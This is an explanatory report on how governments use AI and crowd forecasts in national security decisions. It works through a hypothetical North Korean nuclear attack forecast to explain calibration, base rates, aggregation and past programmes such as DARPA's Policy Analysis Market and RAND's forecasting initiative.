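# Government use of AI forecasts in national security decisions

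## What an AI forecast tells an official

A forecast is a stated probability that a precisely described event will happen by a given date. Governments have long received forecasts from human analysts and have begun to get them from AI systems. An AI forecasting system consists of one or more language models (the sort of program behind ChatGPT), a search tool, a set of instructions and a way of combining the answers into one probability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that these systems now do about as well as skilled people on many short-range questions. At least one firm that builds them, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

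Suppose an official in Washington reads in her morning brief that an AI forecasting system gives a 3% chance that North Korea will use a nuclear weapon in an attack within the next 30 days. A month earlier, the same system gave a 0.3% chance. How should she interpret the new forecast?

The official could note that the odds are still 97 to 3 against and move on. She could also note that the risk has risen tenfold in a month and that nothing else in the brief would kill as many people. Both readings are correct, but senior officials have leaned towards the second, and numbers like this one, or the thinking behind them, already influence policy. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) recounts how Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, explained part of Washington's reluctance to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said that even if the chance of Russian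 nuclear use went only from 5% to 15%, nothing was more serious. The paper also relays the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. Fear of that outcome apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

### What the 3% claims

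The simplest way to read the 3% figure is as a claim about many cases. If the system's probabilities are sound, about three in every hundred events to which it assigns 3% will happen. The forecast for North Korea next month covers only one case, in which the event will either happen or not.

The figure does not indicate a target or the size of an attack, and it is not evidence that Kim Jong Un has decided anything. The official also needs the reasoning behind the number to know why it rose. RAND, an American research organisation that helps government clients with forecasting, lists rationales, trends, accuracy scores and measures of bias among the things a client should receive along with the probability.

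A 30-day forecast does not distinguish a month of raised risk from a lasting increase, which is far more dangerous. If the risk of an attack were 3% in each of twelve successive 30-day periods, the chance of at least one attack across all twelve would be 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. At 0.3% a period, it would be about 3.5%.

A single figure can also hide disagreement among forecasters. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear detonation over London in the following month. Kwong and colleagues report that the estimates ranged from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%, a spread of about seven orders of magnitude. An average of the eight would not have shown this spread, so an official who receives an average should ask how far apart the individual estimates were.

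### Fixing what would count

The event being forecast can also be ambiguous, even when it is worded as plainly as "use a nuclear weapon in an attack". Kwong and colleagues imagine a state that sets off a small nuclear weapon high above international waters and calls it a test. The electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics of an adversary's warships nearby but hurts nobody. This could be classed as a test, a demonstration or an attack. Kwong and colleagues chose not to distinguish between these, and counted any detonation outside the state's own territory as nuclear use. At their workshop on North Korea, the experts mostly thought that a conflict would cross the nuclear threshold through such a "test".

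Under that wider wording, the official's 3% would almost certainly be higher, even if nothing in the world had changed. So when a forecast jumps tenfold, it's worth first checking whether the question changed.

Before anyone makes a forecast, forecasters write down the rules for resolving the question, which means deciding whether the answer is yes or no. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will North Korea conduct a nuclear test within the next six months?*, the organisers said they would use reputable news reports and official government statements. In 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus put a set of nuclear questions to 13 experienced forecasters and defined a nuclear weapon as a bomb that draws its energy mainly from fission or fusion, according to *Russia Ukraine conflict forecasting nuclear risk in 2022*. That definition excludes a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material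 with ordinary explosive, so someone who assumed dirty bombs were included would misread the forecasts.

### Judging the number

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster usually starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable past periods. For example, North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests since 2006, the last in September 2017, according to Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026). Six tests in twenty years, or forty half-years, give a base rate of roughly 15% per half-year. A forecaster who counts only from 2018 finds no tests and would start much lower, so the starting point depends on a judgement about which past period is comparable.

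There is hardly any base rate for a nuclear attack. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, eighty years ago, against a country that did not know such weapons existed. Kwong and colleagues doubt that this case has much bearing on the present. North Korea has never used a nuclear weapon, so an official cannot tell from its record whether to believe a forecast of 0.3% or 3%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Calibration is a property of a whole record, so a single result is little evidence for or against it. In October 2022 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16% (*Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022*, 2022). Russia did not use one. The group had given that outcome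 an 84% chance, but the result alone doesn't prove the forecast right or wrong. Judging the group's calibration would take many forecasts of about 16% on questions that have since been resolved.

The usual way to grade a record is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would give weather forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is:

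Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If North Korea does not attack within the 30 days, the 3% forecast scores (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009, which is close to perfect. If North Korea does attack, it scores (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. A 0% forecast would score 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating their real probability.

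Brier worked through ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The real forecaster scored 0.095, so he could to some extent tell the wet periods from the dry ones. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The figures here are half of his, to fit the scale above.) Always forecasting 30% would have been perfectly calibrated in this sample, but it would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier himself noted that calibration is not enough, and that the most useful forecasts are those that come near 0 or 1 and prove correct.

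### Warnings, reports and orders

An AI forecast about nuclear weapons is different from a warning based on sensor data, though readers may confuse the two. If North Korea launched a missile, satellites and radar would detect it, and the official would have minutes to respond. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how, in the United States, semi-automated systems detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the data. The characteristic error is a false alarm, and technical failures have caused several. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing AI software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Another sensor can check that assessment because the object is already in the sky, but no sensor can confirm a 30-day forecast of something that may never happen.

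An intelligence report is different again, because it mostly describes the present. South Korea's defence minister said in August 2026 that private research organisations estimated North Korea had 80 to 120 nuclear warheads, and that he could not officially confirm the figure, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026). Anews notes that the Federation of American Scientists estimates around 60. These estimates differ by up to a factor of two, but North Korea has a definite number of warheads today, and an inspector with full access to the country could count them. Even a well-placed inspector or spy could not report an attack next month as a fact, because Kim himself may not have decided whether to launch one.

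AI can also be wrong about the present. Agahi cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, in a warning about AI-generated assessments whose underlying intelligence nobody has adequately verified. That failure was the misidentification of a building, which better checking could have caught at the time. Analysts may use both assessments of the present and forecasts. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) recommends that they treat the output of forecasting models as data points to compare with others, and not as finished intelligence. On that view, the official should receive a report that takes the 3% into account, rather than the 3% by itself.

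Finally, an AI forecast does not authorize a nuclear launch. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. There is broad support for keeping such decisions with people. India, which has nuclear weapons, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons have called on the nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

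A forecast can still do harm when humans control the launch order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, and that the more immediate danger is people miscalculating with a machine's help. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's director, raises a similar concern that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of key decisions and the plans that support them. A forecast of "3%, up from 0.3%" can influence a president's decision even though he alone makes it.

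### Why governments want it anyway

Early warning gives a government time to deter, negotiate, bring allies together, or move people and supplies. Even a little more warning can determine whether the government acts before or after the event. Balakrishnan and colleagues begin with the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a few missed signs led to thousands of deaths and then decades of conflict. They name a North Korean nuclear launch towards Seoul among the events that American policymakers most want early warning of.

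Human forecasters can supply that warning, but slowly. The best are superforecasters, who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. A team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to produce a forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An answer that takes three weeks is nearly worthless for a 30-day question. An AI system can update its forecast every morning.

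An AI forecaster can also answer the smaller questions that make up a large one. RAND gives the example of a government deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland. That question becomes how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state by 2027, and then how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. An official concerned with North Korea could break up her problem the same way, and ask for the chance that it puts its nuclear forces on alert, or that it detonates a nuclear weapon outside its territory without attacking anyone. A human team would have to leave out most of these questions, because each one adds paid hours.

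To decide whether to believe the 3%, the official still needs to know whether such a system's forecasts are accurate, and whether anyone could check that for an event that has never happened. She also needs to know which actions the forecast could justify, since preparing needlessly wastes some money, while attacking needlessly could start the war.

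## How governments have used forecasts, from crowds to AI

American defence and intelligence agencies began paying for probability forecasts of war and unrest in the early 2000s, when all the forecasters were human. They tried a betting market, then a tournament, and later supported a standing crowd of forecasters. AI systems now do some of the same work. The public record contains much more about how these programmes produced forecasts than about what officials did with them.

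### A betting market at the Pentagon

In May 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, asked firms to test whether betting markets could forecast events it cared about. One of the two firms it chose, Net Exchange, designed the Policy Analysis Market. In such a market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at three cents, the traders as a group treat the event as about 3% likely. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

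Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has published an account of the plan. Every quarter, traders would forecast the military activity, political instability and economic growth of eight Middle Eastern countries, and American military and financial involvement in each. The designers had hoped to cover the whole world, but they cut back because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been.

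The designers particularly wanted conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other event or policy occurs. A trader could bet, for example, on how unstable Saudi Arabia would become if American troops left. But a market with a hundred basic questions has almost 5,000 possible pairs, and few pairs would attract a buyer and a seller at the same moment. In an early trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades. Net Exchange then turned to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any bet. In laboratory tests, where six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, this method was the most accurate of those the team compared. (It takes 255 separate numbers to fix the probability of every combination of eight yes-or-no events.)

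On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, condemned the project as a plan for "terrorism betting parlors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003). They said terrorists could make money by betting on attacks they were about to carry out. The defence secretary cancelled the project the next morning, before any public trading began.

One of the examples that caused the trouble was a North Korean missile attack. Internet News' *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* reported at the time that the market's website offered contracts on such an attack, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Hanson says that the missile attack and the assassination appeared only on a faint sample screen in the site's background, as colourful examples of the miscellaneous questions traders might one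 day see. Nobody could have bought such a contract because registration had not opened, and North Korea was not one of the eight countries.

The senators' point about profit was weak, because the designers had only $50,000 to subsidise trading and so limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. Manipulation was a more serious worry, since an adversary might willingly lose small sums to mislead the Pentagon. Net Exchange had been running experiments on manipulation from the start, and DARPA listed it as an open question. DARPA also asked whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. If the Pentagon took a high price as a warning and stopped the attack, the traders who had predicted it would lose their money.

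Politics probably mattered more than any of this. As Looney recounts in an academic article, DARPA had already drawn headlines that year for a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. The same DARPA office ran both projects, under John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The Senate had already voted to cut off the office's funding. Within weeks, a commercial betting exchange was offering odds on whether Poindexter would still have his job at the end of August, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). The Policy Analysis Market closed without producing any public forecasts, so its failure doesn't show whether such forecasts would have been accurate.

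### The tournament that beat the analysts

In 2010 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, returned to the idea without the betting. It launched a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which teams competed to find the best way of collecting and combining many people's probability judgements. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and adjusted their combined answers statistically. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material.

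That comparison has made crowd forecasting attractive to governments ever since, but it should be interpreted with some care. Martin takes it from a 2015 paper and from Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the winning team and sells forecasts. The part of the tournament's data that Martin analysed contains 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions. One asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for membership of the European Union by the end of 2011. Forecasters answered between one day and 549 days ahead. A careful reader could learn a lot about these questions from newspapers and public documents. ACE therefore doesn't show that secret intelligence is useless, and it provides little evidence about questions where only one leader knows the decisive fact.

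The statistical adjustment matters to anyone who receives a combined forecast. Martin first averages the forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. He then pushes the average away from 50%:

adjusted forecast = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

Here p is the weighted average. The adjustment raises a crowd average of 70% to 78%. The usual reason for it is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the average is more cautious than it would be if they had pooled everything they knew. In Martin's tests, the adjusted average beat all the more elaborate statistical models he compared it with.

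The same formula works well over hundreds of ordinary political questions, but it would cut the official's 3% to about 0.5%, and she would see only the final figure. She should ask whether anyone adjusted the number before it reached her, and how.

### A standing crowd

After ACE, which was a research contest, governments began to use crowd forecasting continuously. Martin mentions Britain's Cosmic Bazaar. In the United States, a programme called Foretell started at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then became INFER at a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security. RAND partnered with the company behind the platform in February 2024 and relaunched the programme that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

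*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes what the forecasts were for. Some went to RAND researchers studying Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election and China's attempts to build the machines that print advanced chips. An unnamed US government client asked about possible trouble spots, including Syria and the South China Sea. RAND says those forecasts were part of an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely events with severe consequences. The overview does not name any decision that a forecast changed. In most of these projects, a forecast would have reached an official only through a RAND researcher and a report.

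The crowd regularly made forecasts about North Korea. On 13 December 2025, it put the chance of a North Korean nuclear test within six months at 1%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. That is far below the base rate of about 15% since 2006, so the forecasters must have given much more weight to the eight years since the last test.

A nuclear test is far less drastic than a nuclear attack, so the crowd's 1% forecast for a test is a useful check on the official's hypothetical forecasts. Even her earlier forecast of 0.3% a month would add up to about 1.8% over six months, making an attack more likely than the crowd considered a test. If both forecasts had arrived in the same brief, she would have had good reason to ask which was wrong.

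The crowd's page could also have hidden a change at this level, because it showed only whole percentages. An eightfold rise from 0.05% to 0.4% would have appeared as 0% on both days.

RAND has since shut down the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A read-only archive keeps 298 scored questions out of the 409 that the programme published. On the programme, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts and wrote down their reasons for about nine in ten of them. Officials need those reasons to understand why a forecast changed. The archive's notice gives neither a date nor a reason for the closure. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), published in March, still listed the initiative among RAND's programmes, so it probably closed between then and October 2026.

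RAND had finished an AI forecasting system in February 2026. The software may have replaced the crowd, but this is not stated in the notice, and a loss of funding or of a government client would explain the closure equally well.

### Two things called Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Integrated Strategic Forecasting is the name of both RAND's AI system and a method that a group of people could carry out without AI. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND set out the method in a paper with Molly Hickman of Metaculus.

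The method tries to combine two techniques that governments usually use separately. Scenario planners write stories about possible futures, which helps officials rehearse hard choices but doesn't tell them which story is more likely. Crowd forecasters supply probabilities, but only for narrow questions that mean little on their own. The paper proposes writing the scenarios first, identifying the forces behind each one and the signs that it is coming true, and then turning the most informative signs into forecasting questions.

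A planning team working on North Korea might start with a scenario in which Kim Jong Un, losing a conventional war, sets off a nuclear weapon at sea to force a ceasefire. One force behind this scenario would be his fear of being overthrown. One sign of it would be the dispersal of mobile missile launchers, so the team would ask forecasters whether South Korea's military will publicly report such a dispersal by a given date. As the probabilities change, the team would revise its view of the scenario. If a question resolved in a way that surprised everyone, the team would recheck the assumptions behind the question. Officials would get a briefing on the scenarios and the trends, and the process would start again.

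The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* brought the AI system to public notice in spring 2026. The magazine asked RAND for the system's forecast on a popular uprising in Iran. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, higher than many experts would have estimated. It had no classified intelligence, and nobody had done the vetting of inputs and outputs that is customary when a government agency commissions a forecast.

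The answer also does not quite fit the question, because the 20% is not the chance of a revolution. A coup or a foreign invasion could replace the Iranian regime without a popular uprising, and an uprising could fail to replace it.

The Economist does not mention the paper or describe the software as an implementation of its method. The software could plausibly automate the paper's steps, since the two share a name and an institution, but treating them separately is safer until RAND explains the connection. The method relies on experts to choose the questions and review surprising results, and those checks played no part in the Iranian forecast.

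### Why matching the crowd might be enough

Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology and formerly a senior official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, calls the AI system "the better crystal ball". He made a more modest case for AI earlier, in September 2025, when he was co-directing the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He said then that he needed a machine as good as the crowd, not one as good as a superforecaster.

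He reasoned that top human forecasters were scarce. If they charged, say, $20,000 a question, first forecasts on 300 questions would cost $6 million, and the team would still have to update them. An AI system could track all 300 continuously, and RAND could then send its best people to the few questions on which the AI's forecasts suggested that something was happening.

This is a sensible way to run a forecasting office, and it requires less of AI than replacing experts would. Matching the crowd is still difficult, because a crowd's combined forecast usually beats nearly all of its members. The arrangement can also miss threats that the AI system underestimates. If the system puts the risk of a North Korean attack at 0.3% when a good human team would have said 3%, it raises no alarm, so the human team never looks and the mistake may go unnoticed until the attack. A false alarm is less serious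 because it takes up only a few days of the experts' time.

An office could reduce this risk by having people forecast a random sample of the questions the AI system marked as quiet. It could also keep human forecasters on a short list of dangers, such as a North Korean nuclear attack, regardless of what the AI system forecasts.

In similarly restrained advice to the intelligence agencies, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' established methods, not a replacement for them.

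### Models that learn from past violence

Several governments and international bodies use a different sort of model, which learns from records of past conflict and statistics on conditions such as infant mortality. The best-documented examples come from humanitarian and diplomatic work. ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin, pays about 150 researchers around the world to record riots, battles and attacks on civilians. Its model, CAST, uses those records to forecast political violence up to six months ahead. The Economist reports that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, a model run from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The director of VIEWS has also trained NATO officials to use it.

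These models can make very specific forecasts. CAST correctly forecast that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. But criminal factions had already been fighting there, so the model had a conflict to learn from. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, and only where fighting has already begun. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict, and a surprise North Korean attack would be a new conflict.

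Military use is harder to document. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry, an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, as a sign of how AI could help with warning. The Taliban attacked often, so the system's operators could compare predictions with events within days and correct the model, which would not be possible with a system for predicting North Korean attacks.

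In Germany, the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building a "prediction hub" to serve the defence ministry. The developers are adding images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras to try to spot changes in traffic or in the way protesters gather. The Economist described the ministry as a future user, so the project shows official interest but doesn't show that the ministry has used the forecasts yet.

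### What the companies say

Claims about commercial AI systems often come from people with a financial interest in them. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that Rhombus Power, an American company, used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This claim is hard to assess without the original forecasts, their dates and the company's other forecasts from the same period. If a company had also predicted many invasions that didn't happen, it would deserve less credit for predicting one that did.

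Public reports about Mantic, a London firm, also give little detail about government use. The Straits Times reported its work for the British government but did not name a department or describe the work. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) cites Aaron Rosenberg, a Mantic board member and a partner at the investment firm that led its funding round. He says that companies and government agencies around the world have shown interest and that some of them already use Mantic's AI. The article does not specify whether any of those users is a government agency, and Mantic declined to name its customers.

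The claims may still be true. Government clients often insist on secrecy, and Mantic's results in public tournaments give agencies a plausible reason to be interested. But "worked for the British government" could describe a week-long trial in a transport office or daily forecasts for the Ministry of Defence. A published contract or a statement from the department concerned would show which.

### Has an AI forecast decided anything?

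None of these accounts describes an AI forecast that determined a major security action, such as a military strike, a large troop deployment or a change in nuclear alert. In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people still did most strategic warning work in Britain and the United States. Agencies used some AI tools for particular purposes but had not adopted them widely. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then, and agencies may well use it more now.

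Secrecy would hide many such cases. Even if the files were open, it would be difficult to show that a forecast had changed an official's decision, because a historian would need to know what the official would have done without it. An official who moved missile defences to South Korea after reading the 3% forecast might also have seen satellite photographs and taken a call from Seoul that morning.

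The clearest practical effects so far concern smaller decisions, such as how much of a forecast is safe to release. In April 2026 the UN's migration agency forecast that conflict and natural disasters would displace 304,362 people in Somalia within three months. It published less geographical detail than it had, which The Economist links to a concern that such predictions can draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people.

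Forecasts can also influence officials without leaving much of a record. An analyst who sees a sharp rise in the forecast probability for North Korea may spend the morning on that country and put off her work on Iran, and probably no one will record why.

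## How an AI system arrives at a probability

An AI forecasting system reaches a probability in several steps, and changing one step can move the answer by as much as the tenfold rise in the official's brief. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research the same question separately, a supervisor model tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula then adjusts the combined number.

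The same steps apply to the North Korean question. All the probabilities for North Korea below are invented for illustration, except the few calculated from its past record.

### Writing the question

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a complete forecasting question: "Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025?" The question comes with a line of background, the source that will determine the answer (an official announcement from Ukraine's parliament) and the required answer format.

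A usable question about North Korea might be "Will North Korea detonate a nuclear weapon in an attack on another state's territory or forces between 8 October and 6 November 2026?" The rules might add that a statement from the American or South Korean government is enough to resolve the question, that a missile shot down before its warhead explodes doesn't count, and that a launch counts even if Kim never authorised it. Another author could reasonably reverse any of these rules, which would change the probability.

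| What the question asks about | Invented 30-day probability |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack on another state's territory or forces | 3% |
| Any nuclear detonation outside North Korea, including a "test" at sea | 5% |
| Any deliberate detonation, including an underground test at home | 8% |
| Any detonation at all, including an accident at a storage site | 8.1% |

Each event in the table includes the one above it, so the probability should never fall from one row to the next. AI systems often break this rule because they usually handle each question as a separate task. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a system based on the language model GPT-5.1 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, the chance that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (a root-mean-square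 average). For nested events like those in the table, the violations averaged 1.9 points. Violations may be smaller when every probability is tiny, but an error of 1.9 points would be most of the official's 3%.

To make related forecasts more consistent, Yuan and colleagues added a second, smaller model that reads a group of related questions together, along with the first system's forecasts and reasons, and revises all the forecasts. This removed more than four-fifths of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. The official could do a simpler check by having the system answer all four questions on the same morning and seeing whether the probabilities are in the right order.

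### Finding the news

A language model's training data end at a fixed date, so it needs a search tool to get information about later events. In the AIA Forecaster, each of the ten agents chooses its own searches and bases later ones on the results of earlier ones. Simpler systems send a few queries fixed in advance. On ForecastBench, a standard set of test questions, adaptive searching lowered the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. Fixed queries to a weaker search service lowered it only to 0.1217, which may help explain why some earlier researchers found that search made no difference.

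Search had a much larger effect on live questions. Alur and colleagues ran the system on 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025, and its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

For North Korea, a search would return state media threats, South Korean announcements of missile launches, commentary on commercial satellite images, and reports of Kim urging wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. Forty outlets may carry the same news agency story, and an AI system that treats them as forty pieces of evidence will change its forecast too much. The North Korean government also controls the country's press and can plant a story in it.

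Some companies pay for better material. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that Mantic gives its AI system paywalled specialist datasets. Secret information, such as Kim's orders to his missile forces, is not available by subscription.

### A base rate of zero

North Korea has not carried out a nuclear attack in the roughly 240 months since its first nuclear test. Dividing zero by 240 gives a monthly base rate of 0%, but 240 months without an attack don't prove that one is impossible.

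Statisticians have rules for this situation. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, use one called Jeffreys smoothing as a fallback when their other statistical methods fail. It adds half an event to the count and one period to the total:

(0 + 0.5) / (240 + 1) ≈ 0.2% a month

The 240 months without an attack also suggest how high the monthly risk could have been. If the risk was r in every month, the chance of 240 quiet months is (1 − r)²⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1.2%. At 3% a month, the chance would be about 0.07%. At 0.3% a month, it would be about 49%, so a quiet record would not be surprising.

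The record therefore makes it very unlikely that the normal monthly risk has been 3%. It is also consistent with a risk of 0.03%, or practically zero, so it gives a rough upper bound on the usual rate but no useful lower bound. It does not show whether this month is normal. If a system outputs 3%, something in recent events must have raised its estimate well above the base rate.

The estimate also depends on which countries' records are included. Since the bombing of Nagasaki, the nine nuclear-armed states have held these weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war. From that record, the Jeffreys rule gives about 0.008% a month for each state, some 25 times lower than the figure from North Korea's record alone. But in many of those years, the governments holding the weapons had little reason to fear invasion, so the combined record may be a poor guide to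 what Kim would do.

### Splitting the event into stages

When past cases offer so little help, a forecaster can break the event into stages and estimate each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows a commercial system doing this. The blogger asked FutureSearch's AI whether Americans' respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. It explained the estimate as a chain of requirements: treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, win approval in time and reach people willing to use them, and someone would have to measure the decline. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

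A chain for the North Korean attack might have four stages, all within the 30 days:

- North Korean forces exchange fire with South Korean or American forces: 25%.
- If they do, the fighting grows into a war that threatens Kim's rule: 30%.
- If it does, Kim orders a nuclear attack: 50%.
- If he does, a weapon explodes at its target: 80%.

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.03, or 3%

An error in any stage changes the final probability by the same proportion. If the chance that the fighting grows into such a war is 10% rather than 30%, the result is 1%. Small errors in the same direction also build up. If the system has overestimated every stage by a third, the true product is just under 1%, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

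The official can also use the stages to see why the forecast rose. Suppose the first stage was 2.5% a month ago and the others were the same as now. The forecast would then have been 0.3%, and the whole increase would come from a greater risk of shooting, so she could check the reports of border incidents behind it. If the increase came from the third stage, it would rest on a new judgement about what Kim would do in a war, which is much harder to check.

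The chain also leaves out some routes to an attack. Kim could strike without any earlier fighting, or a crew could launch without his order. A careful system would estimate the probability of each of those routes separately and add it to the total. Otherwise, a long chain can make an event look less likely than it is, because each extra stage lowers the product and the other routes are not counted.

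### Ten estimates and one answer

The same system can give different answers to the same question. One run may miss an important article or settle on a poor base rate, and language models generate text with some randomness. Averaging several runs cancels part of this noise. In Alur and colleagues' tests, one forecast per question scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. The median, or middle value, did about as well, at 0.1138.

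The choice between the average and the median matters more when the event is rare. Suppose the ten agents give these probabilities for a North Korean attack: 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 14.5%. The median is 1.75%, but the average is 3%. If the official receives the average, nearly half of that figure comes from the one agent that answered 14.5%.

The supervisor model is meant to handle such cases. Alur and colleagues first tried having a model read all ten forecasts and write a better one. This scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They then told the supervisor to find the points on which the agents disagreed and search for evidence on them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only when the supervisor rates its confidence in the change as high. This version scored 0.1125.

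In the North Korean case, the supervisor might find that the agent that forecast 14.5% had treated a years-old article about missile launchers as this week's news. It might then return 1.7%, the average of the other nine forecasts.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the agents share. If all ten read the same mistaken report, they will agree on a wrong answer. Start-ups try to reduce this risk by having models from different companies debate, according to the Hindustan Times. In *ForecastAgentSearch*, Cai, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose picking specialist agents to suit each question, such as one on oil markets and another on religious tensions, but they have not published any results.

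A system can also combine its forecast with one that people have already made. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions, using language models without search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical methods. Even so, combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by about 3%, because the models made somewhat different mistakes. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved the benefit. An official who wants a second opinion should therefore keep her analysts' estimate out of the system's instructions.

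### Correcting the number

Language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that models would give 95% to outcomes that were already certain, with explanations such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." Likewise, a raw 3% may be the figure a model usually gives for outcomes that will almost certainly not happen.

The AIA Forecaster corrects for this with the formula that Martin applied to human crowds, but with an exponent of √3 (about 1.73) instead of 1.5. The formula turns 70% into 81%, and the ten agents' average of 3% into 0.24%. The system would have to start from about 12% to report 3%.

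Alur and colleagues measured the following gains from this step and the others they tested. The gains can't be added together because the experiments had different starting points.

| Component | Compared with | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | No search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
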